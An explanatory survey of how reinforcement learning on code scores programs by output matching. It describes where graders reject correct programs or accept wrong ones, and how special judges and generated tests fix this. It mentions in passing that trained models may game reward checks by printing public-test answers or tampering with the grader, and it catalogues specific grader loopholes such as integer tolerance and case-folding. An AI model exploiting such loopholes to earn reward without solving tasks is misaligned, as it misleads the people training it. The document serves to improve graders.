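# Output matching and special judges in reinforcement learning on code

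## How code models are trained on test results

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring its sampled answers with an automatic check and shifting the model towards answers that score well. The check usually compares a final result with an answer key in mathematics, while in programming it runs the model's code on test inputs and examines what it prints. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks, traces the name to the Tülu 3 training recipe and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular.

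The check is easy to run and needs no human labels, and researchers have widely assumed that a model cannot easily game it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives reward hacking as a reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks. In large training runs, these reward models are prone to it, meaning that the model being trained finds ways to score well without doing the task. But the usual check on programs is crude. It compares the printed text with one stored answer, so it rejects some correct programs and accepts some wrong ones. Programming contests face the same difficulty, and their organisers handle it with special judges, small programs that each check the outputs for one problem.

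### A contest problem and its tests

Many of the training problems come from competitive programming, where contestants write short programs under time pressure. *CodeElo* (2025) describes a problem on Codeforces, a popular contest site, as having a time limit, a memory limit, a statement of the task, a description of the input and output formats, and a few worked examples. The statement also restricts the input, for example to lists of at most 100,000 numbers or graphs without cycles. The contestant's program reads the input as text and prints its answer as text.

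*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a competitive programming problem as a statement plus two sets of tests. Contestants can see the public tests, but the private tests are hidden and decide the result. The private tests can be far more demanding. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) shows a Codeforces problem with more than a hundred hidden tests, which are much longer than the examples. Each test pairs an input with a reference output, which usually comes from running a reference solution on that input. A reference solution is a program that the problem's author knows or believes to be correct.

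Fu and colleagues then divide judging into two functions. An execution function runs the program on a test input and returns what it printed. A judgment function compares that output with the reference output and returns one of six verdicts: accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded, memory limit exceeded, compile error or runtime error. The program solves the problem only if the verdict on every private test is "accepted". Only the choice between "accepted" and "wrong answer" depends on comparing outputs, since the other four verdicts concern how the program ran.

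### One training step

In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, for example, the model receives 128 problems in each of the first 23 rounds of the coding stage. It writes 64 sampled answers, called rollouts, to each problem, or 8,192 per round. Later rounds allow longer answers and use 64 problems. The training of DeepSeek-R1 also produced 8,192 answers at a time, 16 to each question, and split them into 16 batches for the updates.

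The rollout goes to the grader, the program that turns a model's code into a reward. The grader first extracts the code from the rollout. In *Rufus-Air*, it takes the last block the model marked as Python. The grader then runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory, so an endless loop cannot stall training. These limits can differ from the contest's. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) allows three times the reference solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30.

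*Rufus-Air* uses at most 50 tests per problem and runs the same ones on every rollout. About half of its problems test a named function with assertions. In the other half, as in a programming contest, the program reads text input and prints text output, which the grader compares with the reference output. The reward is 1 if the program passes all the selected tests and 0 otherwise. Together AI, in its write-up of the DeepCoder model, says it avoids partial credit because a model might learn to print the answers to the public tests directly or to handle only the easy cases.

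Under this all-or-nothing rule, a single wrongly rejected output denies a correct program the entire reward, while a wrong program gets the reward only if it passes every test. If the comparison rejected 1% of valid outputs, independently from test to test, a correct program would pass all of 50 tests only about 60% of the time.

The last part of the step updates the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It judges each rollout against the other rollouts for the same problem:

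```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

`G` is the number of rollouts for the problem, and `r_i` is the reward of rollout number `i`. The mean is the average reward in the group, and `std` is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that average. The result, `A_i`, is the rollout's advantage, the signed weight it gets in the update. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one less likely. In the basic version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage, so the update treats the faulty line in a failed program the same as the other lines.

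If the grader accepts one of four rollouts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.43 when calculated by dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. The accepted program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected program gets −0.58. With one success among sixteen, the advantages are +3.87 and −0.26, so a rare success weighs more than a common one. The scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantages. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and the formula turns these into the same advantages.

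When every rollout in a group has the same reward, each reward equals the group's mean, and the model learns nothing from that group. *Rufus-Air* therefore drops problems that the model solves in all four trial attempts made before training. It uses GSPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares rewards with the group's mean but limits how far the model may move on each answer as a whole instead of token by token. Over 34 rounds the average reward rose from 0.26 to 0.42. On LiveCodeBench v6, a benchmark of programming problems, the best checkpoint solved 75.9% of problems with a single sampled program (pass@1, averaged over samples), compared with 68.6% before the coding stage.

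### The parts of a grader that can fail

This kind of grader depends on its test inputs, its reference outputs and its comparison rule, and any one of these can be wrong while the other two are correct.

A program with a subtle bug, or one that is far too slow, can pass if the test inputs are too few or too easy. Test inputs can also violate the problem's constraints. Wang and colleagues give the example of topological sorting, where the task is to list the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forward. The graph is supposed to have no cycles. If a test contains a cycle, no correct answer exists, so the reference solution's output is meaningless, and a correct program may well print something else and fail. Wang and colleagues checked the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, a widely used dataset, and found that only 67.1% satisfied their problems' constraints.

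Reference outputs can be wrong if the reference solution has a bug. They can also be correct but incomplete, because the stored text is only one correct answer and the problem may allow others.

The comparison rule determines whether the grader accepts valid outputs that differ from the reference output. Under exact match, the grader accepts an output only if its text equals the reference output, usually after trimming spaces. Heuristic matching loosens this with rules that are the same for all problems, such as allowing small differences in decimal numbers or ignoring capitalization. Better tests do not fix a rule that is wrong for a problem, because more inputs give a correct program more chances to print a valid answer that differs from the reference output.

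Gupta and Joshi also list faulty answer extraction and access that lets the model tamper with the grader as sources of error. Extraction seems to be a minor problem in *Rufus-Air*, where 98–100% of answers had the required code block from the start.

### Why the official tests and judges are missing

Contest sites have tests and judging programs made by people who know the problems well, but training sets mostly lack them. Codeforces, LeetCode and AtCoder publish their problems but not their test cases, as Wang and colleagues note. *Flows* (2023) nevertheless reports scraping hidden tests for many Codeforces problems, though sometimes only a subset of the tests, while LeetCode exposed none. The USACO, a programming olympiad, makes its tests public.

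When a problem's original tests are unavailable, dataset builders write their own. DeepSeek-AI collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder without the original tests, and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate inputs. The team then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests, and kept the tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions. Other builders alter existing tests at random or ask a language model to write inputs directly.

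Judging programs are even scarcer. Wang and colleagues compare seven earlier code datasets, including CodeContests, APPS and TACO, and find no problem-specific judging program in any of them. CodeContests was released with AlphaCode, an early contest-solving system, and its grader ran each program and compared the outputs with the expected ones. For evaluation, the AlphaCode and *Flows* teams both got around this by submitting programs to the contest site to be judged by its own system. That seems impractical for a training run that produces thousands of programs a round.

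*Rufus-Air* has one safeguard against broken graders. It keeps a problem only if at least one program written by a separate, stronger model passes the tests. This removes problems whose grader rejects every program, but a problem whose grader rejects most correct programs can still get through, since only one program's output has to happen to match the expected output.

### Counting wrong verdicts

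To measure a grader one needs programs whose correctness is already known. Past contest submissions serve well, because the contest site has judged them. Wang and colleagues drew up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each problem and ran them all through the grader. The counts below are invented, for a single problem:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
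| Wrong programs | 10 (false positives) | 90 | 100 |

"Positive" always means "accepted". A false negative is a correct program or output that the grader rejects, and a false positive is a wrong one that it accepts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the grader accepts, 80% in the table. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects, 90% in the table. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader that rejects everything has a perfect TNR. A common summary of the two is Youden's J, which is TPR + TNR − 1, or 0.7 for the grader in the table.

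Wang and colleagues read a low TNR as a sign of thin coverage and a low TPR mainly as a sign of flawed tests, because a correct program should pass any valid test. But they note that a correct program can fail a valid test when the comparison rule accepts only one of several right answers.

### Problems with more than one right answer

A multi-answer problem is one in which at least one input has more than one correct output. Suppose the task is to print two positive integers that add up to the given number:

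```
Input:             5
Reference output:  1 4
```

A program that prints "2 3" also solves the problem, but exact match rejects it, even though the test input and reference output are both correct. When more than one answer is valid, the problem statement often includes a phrase like "if there are several solutions, print any of them".

A special judge, also called a checker, is a program written for one problem that decides whether an output is valid. In *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), it reads the test input, the reference output and the tested program's output, and returns a yes or a no. For the sum problem, it would check that the output consists of two positive integers that add up to 5, without using the stored "1 4". *CodeElo* found that 30 of 100 randomly selected contest problems needed such a judge. Besides problems with several solutions, *AutoCode* (2025) lists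 decimal answers that are correct within a tolerance and flexible formats that accept both "YES" and "Yes". General matching rules can cover many cases of those last two kinds. Problems with several solutions can have too many correct outputs to store. For example, a graph with n nodes can have up to n! valid topological orders, which is more than two quintillion for 20 nodes.

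## Why output matching rejects correct programs

A correct program can fail an output comparison for four reasons. It may format its answer differently from the reference output, round a number differently, or print another valid answer. Or the test input may break the problem's rules, so that correct programs crash or disagree on it. General matching rules can handle most differences in formatting and rounding, but not multiple valid answers or invalid inputs.

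### Formatting

The strictest rule compares the two texts character by character. Sphere Engine, a service that runs and judges submitted programs, offers this rule as its "exact judge". In the earlier problem of finding two positive integers that add up to 5, the reference output is `1 4`. Below, `\n` stands for a line break.

```
Reference output:   "1 4"
Program's output:   "1 4\n"     rejected
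```

Python's print command adds that line break by itself, so a character the programmer never typed can fail a correct program.

Trimming trailing whitespace before comparing outputs keeps a checker from rejecting a correct program over it. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that writes tests for contest problems. Its default comparison removes spaces and line breaks from the end of each line and of the whole output, and requires everything else to match.

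```
Reference output:   "1 4"
Program's output:   "1 4 \n"    accepted
Program's output:   "1  4"      rejected (two spaces)
Program's output:   "1\n4"      rejected (two lines)
```

A looser rule splits both texts at whitespace and compares the resulting tokens in order. (A token here is an unbroken run of visible characters, not a language model's token.) Sphere Engine gets the same effect by deleting whitespace at both ends and replacing each remaining run of whitespace with a single space. This rule accepts the two outputs that trimming rejected, but the tokens must still be identical.

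```
Reference output:   "YES"
Program's output:   "Yes"       rejected
```

Some contest problems explicitly allow answers to vary in case. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* reprints a Codeforces problem about typing with the backspace key, whose statement allows "YES" and "NO" in any mixture of capital and small letters. The AlphaCode grader ignored case in all problems because the team found it hard to extract each problem's formatting rules from its statement. However, ignoring case and spacing in every problem can let wrong answers pass, since in some problems they are part of the answer.

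### Rounding

Computers store most decimal numbers approximately, so two correct calculations can end in slightly different digits. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 prints as 0.30000000000000004, while 3 / 10 prints as 0.3. Programs also differ in how many decimal places they print. Token comparison treats all of these differing outputs as different answers.

A judge with numeric tolerance reads the tokens as numbers and accepts a small difference. Sphere Engine has one judge that requires |x − y| < 0.01, which it suggests for the area of a triangle. Another has a limit of 0.000001, for values such as a sine. The AlphaCode grader used 0.00001 for every problem.

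```
Reference output:   "0.3"
Program's output:   "0.30000000000000004"    accepted
```

A limit that suits small numbers can be too strict for large ones. Problem statements therefore often allow a relative error, which is the difference divided by the size of the correct answer. Suppose a statement allows a relative error of one in a million:

```
Reference output:   "2000000"
Program's output:   "2000000.5"
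```

The relative error is 0.00000025, so the output is valid, but a grader that allows an absolute difference of at most 0.00001 rejects it. The ready-made decimal checkers in CodeContests+, the dataset from Wang and colleagues, accept an output if either the absolute or the relative error is small enough. They offer three limits, ranging from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹, and a person or model still has to choose the one that fits the problem statement.

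A numeric tolerance can't fix the rejection of a correct program that prints "2 3" when the reference output is "1 4". Both numbers differ from the reference by 1, and a tolerance wide enough to accept them would also accept "2 4", which is wrong because it adds up to 6 instead of 5.

### Several valid answers

Another general rule that seems worth trying is to ignore the order of the tokens. He and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for a list in any order, where the grader can sort both lists before comparing them. In the sum problem, this rule would accept "4 1" but still reject "2 3". It would also be useless for a sorting problem, because it would accept the right numbers in any order.

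A cleverer matching rule would not solve the problem, because it would still compare only the program's output with the reference output, and whether an output is valid also depends on the input. An example is topological sorting with three nodes, where an arrow from 1 to 2 means that 1 must come before 2.

```
                    Graph A         Graph B
Arrows:             1→2             1→2, 2→3
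Reference output:   "1 2 3"         "1 2 3"
Program's output:   "1 3 2"         "1 3 2"
Correct verdict:    accept          reject
```

Suppose a problem asks for an order of a graph's nodes in which every arrow points from an earlier node to a later one, and the reference output is "1 2 3". If the only arrow goes from 1 to 2, node 3 can go anywhere, so "1 3 2" is also correct. If there is also an arrow from 2 to 3, "1 3 2" is wrong. Any rule that compares only the two outputs must give the same verdict for both graphs, so it will be wrong about one of them. To avoid this error, a grader has to read the graph and check the order against its arrows, which makes it a special judge.

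Storing every valid order doesn't solve the problem either, because n nodes can have up to n! of them. Only a graph with no arrows reaches that maximum, but graphs with arrows often still have too many orders to store. For example, if 20 nodes form ten separate pairs with one arrow in each pair, every arrow halves the count, which leaves 20!/2¹⁰, or more than two quadrillion orders.

When a problem seemed to have several valid answers, the AlphaCode team accepted only the output that most human solutions printed, and acknowledged that this could underestimate their model's performance. They also considered accepting any output that some human solution had printed, but found that this significantly increased false positives while reducing false negatives.

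Problem setters can sometimes avoid the issue by asking for a particular answer. Sphere Engine gives the example of prime factorization. A program could print the prime factors of 12 in any order, but if the statement asks for a sorted list, only "2 2 3" is correct and token comparison is enough. However, builders of training sets mostly use existing problem statements unchanged.

### Invalid test inputs

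The remaining cause is the tests themselves. The AlphaCode team created many of the tests in CodeContests by randomly changing existing test inputs. They flipped bits, raised or lowered integers, and swapped or replaced characters. On average, a training problem has 79 of these tests, 2 public examples, and 15 hidden tests from the contest site.

Random changes can break the rules of the problem. Suppose the task is to print the smallest of n numbers, with n on the first line:

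```
Original input:     3
                    5 1 4

Mutated input:      4
                    5 1 4
```

Consider the case where a test input gives n as 4 but lists only three numbers on the second line. A program that ignores n and takes the minimum of that line prints 1, while a program that looks up four numbers crashes. Both programs are correct on every valid input, but if the stored output is 1, the grader rejects the second, which relied on the input format in the problem statement.

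The AlphaCode team guarded against this by running 30 correct solutions on each mutated input and keeping the input only if all 30 printed the same output. This catches many bad inputs but not all. If 5% of correct programs behave differently on some invalid input, there is about a 21% chance that 30 randomly chosen correct programs all agree on it. The test then stays in the dataset and rejects that 5%.

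Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the tests in CodeContests are invalid. Some of these tests are harmless because every correct program happens to print the same thing, so invalidity causes at most about a third of the tests to reject correct programs.

The filter also discards mutated inputs for which the 30 solutions print different valid answers. False negatives from multiple valid answers should therefore arise mostly on the public and hidden tests, which did not go through this filter. Someone has to fix or delete invalid tests, because loosening the comparison rule won't repair them.

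### How many problems are affected

Zheng and colleagues surveyed 34,757 Python problems from the PrimeIntellect dataset, which draws on APPS, CodeContests, TACO and Codeforces problems. They used a language model, Qwen3-235B, to check whether exact match was inadequate for each problem. It flagged 14.57%, or about 5,060 problems. Of these, 78.26% allow several answers and 21.74% need a numeric tolerance.

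They also ran the reference solutions, and 59.01% failed under exact match. The introduction ties this figure to the flagged problems, though the body of the paper could be read as applying it to the whole dataset. The introduction's reading is much more plausible, because otherwise exact match would reject the reference solutions of more than 20,000 problems, most of which have only one right answer. On the introduction's reading, the failures affect about 3,000 problems, or 8.6% of the dataset.

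A reference solution can fail its own problem's tests when the stored outputs come from a different program, such as the problem setter's, that printed another valid answer. Some of the failures could also come from invalid tests or mistakes in the solutions. Even when a flagged problem's reference solution passes, exact match may still reject other correct programs, because the pass shows only that one correct program agrees with the stored outputs. The 8.6% is therefore a rough guide to how many problems exact match damages, and it doesn't estimate how many correct programs fail on each of them.

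The flags contain errors because a language model made them from the problem statements. The model was prompted to look for phrases such as "print any of them" and for answers with decimals, so it could easily have missed statements that allow several answers without saying so. The flags also include problems that general rules can handle. If a suitable numeric tolerance handles the decimal problems, the share that needs its own judge program falls to about 11.4%.

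Zheng and colleagues later made a second count while preparing a training set. They selected about 26,000 problems that had a reference solution and at least five tests, and this time used DeepSeek-V3.2, which flagged 2,800 of them, or about 11%. For 1,200 of these (43% of the flagged problems and 4.6% of the set), the reference solution failed exact match but passed a special judge that a language model had written. This count is stricter than the 59.01% because it excludes solutions that the special judge also rejected, so it may better estimate the damage from the comparison rule alone.

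Other estimates of how common such problems are run higher:

| Source | Problems | Basis for the figure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, survey | 34,757 from several datasets | Qwen3-235B read the statements | 14.57% |
| Zheng and colleagues, training set | About 26,000 of the same kind | DeepSeek-V3.2 read the statements | About 11% |
| He and colleagues | 26,600 from 13 contest sites | GPT-4o read the statement and a correct program | 25.4% |
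| *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* | 117 from Codeforces | Outputs of correct human programs | About 25% |
| Wang and colleagues | Codeforces in general | Estimate, with no count given | About 25% |

*CodeElo*'s figure of 30 in 100 contest problems is higher still.

The estimates differ partly because the teams counted different things. He et al. told GPT-4o that a problem may need its own judging function even if the statement never mentions several answers, and they included problems whose output is a list in any order. Zheng et al.'s prompt relies more on explicit wording in the statement. The AlphaCode team used only the outputs of correct human programs. They counted a problem as having several answers if, on any one test, those programs printed at least five different outputs, or two different outputs that each came from more than one program. This method finds problems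 whose statements give no hint of several answers, but it misses those where the human programs happened to agree. It could also count some problems where the programs only rounded differently.

The choice of problems also matters. Three of the high figures come from Codeforces or similar contest problems, while the PrimeIntellect dataset is a mixture. That can't be the full explanation, because He and colleagues' set is a mixture too. Without a common set of human-labelled problems, it is hard to say how much of the difference is real. Between a tenth and a third of problems seems a fair range, depending on the collection and on whether decimals count.

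### How often CodeContests rejects correct programs

The number of correct programs a grader rejects has to be measured separately from the number of multi-answer problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of giving a model many attempts at each problem, includes an early check. Of the 165 test problems in CodeContests, 122 come with correct Python solutions. For 35 of those 122 (29%), the tests rejected at least some of the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. The study attributed the rejections to tests that accept only one of several valid outputs and to mutated inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the statement specifies a positive integer.

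Wang and colleagues repeated this kind of check on a far larger scale, with 1.72 million labelled submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the CodeContests tests had a TPR of at most 0.1 and a TNR of at least 0.9, meaning they rejected nearly all programs, correct or not. Youden's J for such a problem lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the verdict carries almost no information about whether a program is correct. Wang and colleagues give the same two explanations as *Large Language Monkeys*, invalid tests and the lack of special judges, but don't say how much each contributes.

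This result would make about 40% of the problems useless for training, but later measurements of the TPR are much higher. If 4,000 of 10,166 problems have a TPR of at most 0.1, the average cannot exceed about 65%, even if the grader accepts every correct program for the rest. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 11 million submissions and found an average TPR of 85.18% for the same tests. In a study by He and colleagues, which used ten human submissions to each of 800 Codeforces problems and took verdicts from the contest site, the CodeContests tests accepted 86.26% of the correct submissions. For programs written by three language models, the figure was between 86% and 90%, although the researchers had to reimplement the CodeContests method for AtCoder problems.

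How Cai and colleagues chose their programs explains some of the gap. They kept a submission as correct only if it passed all of the problem's public tests. If they used ordinary matching to check this, they removed correct programs that print a different valid answer to a public example, and output matching tends to reject those same programs. They also dropped submissions that would not compile or run in their system. Both steps raise the TPR. But He and colleagues relied on verdicts from the contest sites, without any such filter, and got a similar result.

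The comparison rule may account for more of these rejections. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work as mostly comparing outputs character by character, while the AlphaCode grader ignored spacing and case. If the audit used the stricter rule on the old tests, a trailing line break could fail almost every correct program for a problem, which is the pattern the audit found. This is only a guess, but it would help explain how the tests for so many problems could reject nearly all correct programs when the mutated tests had already passed a filter that required 30 solutions to agree.

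Other datasets show how much these averages depend on the set-up. He and colleagues report that their own tests accept 93.03% of correct human submissions, but Cai and colleagues measured 68.06% for the same dataset. The claim about 4,000 nearly useless problems therefore needs some caution. The average rejection rate for CodeContests, around one correct program in seven, has better support because two teams found it using different programs and labels.

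An average like this can hide large differences between problems. He and colleagues found that the CodeContests tests accepted 90% of correct human programs for the easiest problems but 80% for the hardest group. For TACO, whose test inputs come directly from a language model, the rate fell from 89% to 74%. So correct solutions to hard problems, which are already rare, are also the most likely to be rejected.

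Adding tests does not make output matching reject fewer correct programs, and may make it reject slightly more. When Cai and colleagues measured three versions of CodeContests+, the TPR fell from 85.68% with about 25 tests per problem to 83.84% with about 97. Replacing string matching with a special judge raised the TPR on every dataset they compared, but slightly lowered the TNR.

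## Why output matching accepts wrong programs

A grader can accept a wrong program in two ways. The program may print a wrong answer that a loose comparison rule accepts, or it may print the right answer on every stored test and fail only on inputs that the test set lacks. A stricter rule would catch the first kind of error, but no comparison rule can catch the second, because the program's output on the stored tests is correct.

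### Tolerance applied to integers

A general matching rule that rescues correct programs on one problem can admit wrong ones on another. The details depend on the code. A 2025 code change, inclusionAI's *Support functioncall for math and code verify* (commit b3bedd7b9d), adds a grader to AReaL, an open-source system for training language models by reinforcement learning. The developers adapted this grader from the one in LiveCodeBench. When a program prints text, the grader tries these comparisons in order:

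1. Trim the ends of both texts, and then of each printed line, and accept if the texts match.
2. Remove blank lines and accept if the remaining lines match.
3. If every line is a single number, and at least one line is not a plain string of digits, accept if all the numbers agree within a tolerance.

The tolerance is the default in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. For a printed number x and a reference number y, it requires

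```
|x − y| ≤ 0.00000001 + 0.00001 × |y|
```

For large numbers, only the relative part of the tolerance matters. If the reference is 1,000,000,007, the allowed error is about 10,000. The condition in step 3 seems meant to ensure that integers are compared exactly, but it checks only for digits, which excludes minus signs and decimal points.

| Reference output | Program's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
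| 1000000007 | 1000010007 | rejected |
| 1000000007 | 1000010007.0 | accepted |
| -1000000007 | -1000010007 | accepted |
| -1, then 1000000007 on the next line | -1, then 1000010007 on the next line | accepted |

The case in the last row could easily come up in practice, because contest problems often ask for −1 when no answer exists, and one test input often contains several cases. A single −1 then switches on the tolerance for every other number in the output. The rule is also too strict when decimals share a line, because it cannot parse a line with two numbers and so applies no tolerance.

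Contest problems often require the remainder after dividing by 1,000,000,007 when the full count would be too long to print. A random guess would still almost never pass, because if the reference is about 500 million, the tolerance covers roughly one in 100,000 possible remainders. The programs that benefit are near misses, such as one that forgets to count the empty set and is off by one. With the tolerance on, an off-by-one answer passes whenever the reference is at least 100,000. Gupta and Joshi describe the same fault in a mathematics checker, which accepts off-by-one answers when the reference is at least 10,000.

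Tests with small answers reduce this problem. If the correct answer to a test is −7, the tolerance is far too narrow to accept −6, so the off-by-one program fails that test and loses the whole reward. The program passes only if every test that triggers its bug has a large answer.

For problems that ask for a function instead of a full program, AReaL's grader also accepts a returned value that equals the first element of the stored list. This rule is presumably meant for datasets that wrap each answer in an extra list. But if the correct answer is the list `[1, 4]`, a function that returns only `1` passes.

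### Letter case, small decimals and cut-off outputs

AReaL's grader treats "Yes" and "YES" as different, but the grader in CCFlows, a tool for evaluating models on Codeforces problems, converts both outputs to lower case before comparing them. It also replaces every run of whitespace with one space, splits the texts into tokens, and accepts two numbers that differ by less than 0.01. The CCFlows developers based this grader, which is in *testing_utils_codeforces.py*, on the one for the APPS dataset.

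Suppose the task is to capitalize the first letter of a word:

```
Input:              apple
Reference output:   Apple
Program's output:   apple       accepted
```

A program that copies its input to its output passes every test for this problem, however many tests there are. The numeric rule can also accept wrong programs when the correct answers are small decimals. For example, if a problem asks for a probability and the correct answers in the tests are all below 0.01, a program that always prints 0 passes.

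With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, the grader can accept a wrong integer, even though two different integers are at least 1 apart. When the integers differ, the grader converts them to floating-point numbers and compares them again. Floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, and near 10¹⁸ they are 128 apart. The grader therefore accepts 1000000000000000050 when the reference is 1000000000000000000, because both convert to the same number. Contest answers of that size are not rare, since they still fit in a 64-bit integer.

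CCFlows also has an option for tests that a website has cut short and ended with "...". With the option on, the grader drops the last line of the program's output and passes the program if nothing is left, so any program that prints one line or nothing passes. Websites cut off long tests, which are the most likely to expose a slow program. The option is off by default in the main evaluation function.

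### Comparing lists as sets

The AReaL file still contains an even looser comparison, which the developers have disabled by turning it into a comment. It would convert each line to a set of tokens, and the whole output to a set of lines. A set has no order and no duplicates, so all of these would match:

```
Reference output:   "1 2 2 3"
Program's output:   "3 2 1 2"    accepted (wrong order)
Program's output:   "1 1 2 3"    accepted (wrong numbers)
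Program's output:   "1 2 3"      accepted (one number missing)
```

This is meant to help with problems that accept a list in any order. On the topological sorting problem from earlier, though, it would make the check useless, because every order, valid or invalid, contains each number from 1 to n once. A program could ignore the arrows, print "1 2 3 … n", and pass every test.

When they are wrong for a problem, rules about case and order are riskier than a numeric tolerance, because they fail on every test, not just those with large answers. They are likely to affect fewer problems, though, since most tasks do not depend on capital letters.

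### Corner cases

Suppose the task is to print the largest of n numbers, and a program solves it like this:

```
best = 0
for x in numbers:
    best = max(best, x)
print(best)
```

The program is right unless all the numbers are negative, in which case it prints 0. A valid but unusual input like this is called a corner case. If a test has ten random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all ten are negative is 1 in 1,024. Even 50 such tests have only about a 5% chance of exposing the bug, while someone who thinks of it can expose it with one test.

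Random tests have a similar weakness when a problem has only a few possible answers. If the task is to print "Yes" for connected graphs and "No" for others, and nearly every random graph is connected, a program that always prints "Yes" may pass every test.

### Slow programs

A program can also print the right answer to every input and still fail under the contest's rules because it takes too long. He et al. give the example of a task on a rooted tree, a branching structure in which every node except the root has one parent. Each link has a length, and the program must add up the distances from all nodes to the root.

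A simple program finds each node's distance from the root by walking up from that node. A faster program works down from the root and adds one to the parent's distance to get each node's distance, so it needs only about n steps for n nodes. In a random tree, the typical depth grows with the logarithm of n, so with 100,000 nodes the simple program needs on the order of a million steps and finishes quickly. But if the tree is a chain, in which every node has at most one child, the simple program needs about five billion steps.

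A test must be both large and unusually shaped to expose this program. The program takes fewer than 5,000 steps on a chain of 100 nodes, and a random tree of 100,000 nodes is too shallow to expose it. A language model is unlikely to write out 100,000 links directly, but it can write a few lines of code that generate them.

A grader can also accept programs that are too slow. AReaL's grader allows six seconds per test by default, whatever the limit in the problem statement, so a program that takes five seconds can pass in training even if the contest allows only two.

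Slowness seems to be a bigger problem for model-written code than for human code. In He and colleagues' samples, 30.0% of the wrong programs from three language models failed because they ran out of time, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs.

### Generating harder tests

He and colleagues designed their pipeline around these weaknesses. GPT-4o produces up to three groups of inputs for each problem:

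- It writes ten small inputs directly, imitating the examples in the statement.
- It writes a function that generates random inputs within the problem's limits, and the pipeline runs this 20 times. If the problem has a few fixed answers, such as "Yes" and "No", it instead writes one function for each answer, and the pipeline runs each ten times.
- It describes several flawed programs, such as brute-force ones, works out where they would fail or run too slowly, and writes a function for each such situation. The pipeline runs each of these ten times as well.

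The model also writes a function that discards inputs that break the problem's rules. The pipeline then runs up to eight human-written reference solutions and uses their outputs if two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The average cost was $0.23 per problem.

The team tested the result on the human submissions and model-written programs described earlier. Each of the three models wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder. The correct verdicts came from official tests for the AtCoder programs and from the contest site for the rest.

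Their main measure is precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Unlike the TNR, precision depends on how many of the graded programs are correct. The invented grader from earlier accepts 80% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Given 100 correct and 100 wrong programs, it accepts 80 correct and 10 wrong, for a precision of 89%. Given 10 correct and 190 wrong programs, it accepts 8 correct and 19 wrong, and its precision falls to 30%. The grader's acceptance rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the rewards go to wrong programs.

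That is roughly what happens when a weak model attempts hard problems. These are the precision figures for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, with level 1 the easiest:

| Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 92.6% | 63.9% | 39.3% | 10.8% |
| TACO | 96.4% | 76.0% | 53.8% | 17.8% |
| He and colleagues, directly written inputs only | 88.3% | 44.4% | 29.0% | 8.0% |
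| The same, plus random generators | 95.0% | 53.2% | 62.8% | 47.7% |
| The same, plus inputs aimed at flawed programs | 95.2% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.9% |

On the hardest problems, about nine in ten programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. The full set of new tests raised precision on these problems by about 38 percentage points over TACO and 45 over CodeContests. These figures probably rest on few correct programs, because every test set accepted exactly 90%, 95% or 100% of them.

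Inputs that a model wrote directly did worse than either older dataset, so asking a model for tests is not enough. Random generators helped most on the hardest problems, and inputs aimed at flawed programs helped most at level 2. Adding the inputs aimed at flawed programs lowered recall (the TPR) by less than one point for each source of programs.

The new tests raised precision by 11.2 points and recall by 11.0, averaged over all four sources of programs and both older datasets. The gain over CodeContests was larger in precision (14.3 points, against 6.4 in recall), while the gain over TACO was larger in recall (15.6 points, against 8.2 in precision). On human submissions, TACO had the higher precision, 81.5% to 79.1%, though it rejected many more correct programs. The new tests therefore seem less suited to people's mistakes than to those of language models, which are the ones that tests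 need to catch in training.

### How many wrong programs the usual tests catch

The few examples in a problem statement catch far fewer wrong programs than a full test set. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, had three DeepSeek models write eight programs for each problem in CodeContests and compared three sets of tests:

| Tests | TNR |
|---|---|
| Public tests from CodeContests | 47.2% |
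| Generated tests from CodeContests | 84.3% |
| Tests from Fu and colleagues | 87.8% |

The public tests, about two per problem, accepted more than half of the wrong programs. To make their own tests, Fu and colleagues had a language model write code that generates 80 regular inputs and 20 boundary inputs per problem. They prompted it for inputs on which brute-force programs run out of time.

The comparison's labels are a weakness because the team derived them from the tests being compared, not from the contest site's verdicts. A program counted as correct if it passed all three sets of tests, including the team's own, and as wrong otherwise. A label is therefore mistaken if a wrong program passes all three sets or a faulty test rejects a correct program. In the second case, the rejection counts as catching a wrong program, so a faulty test can raise its set's TNR.

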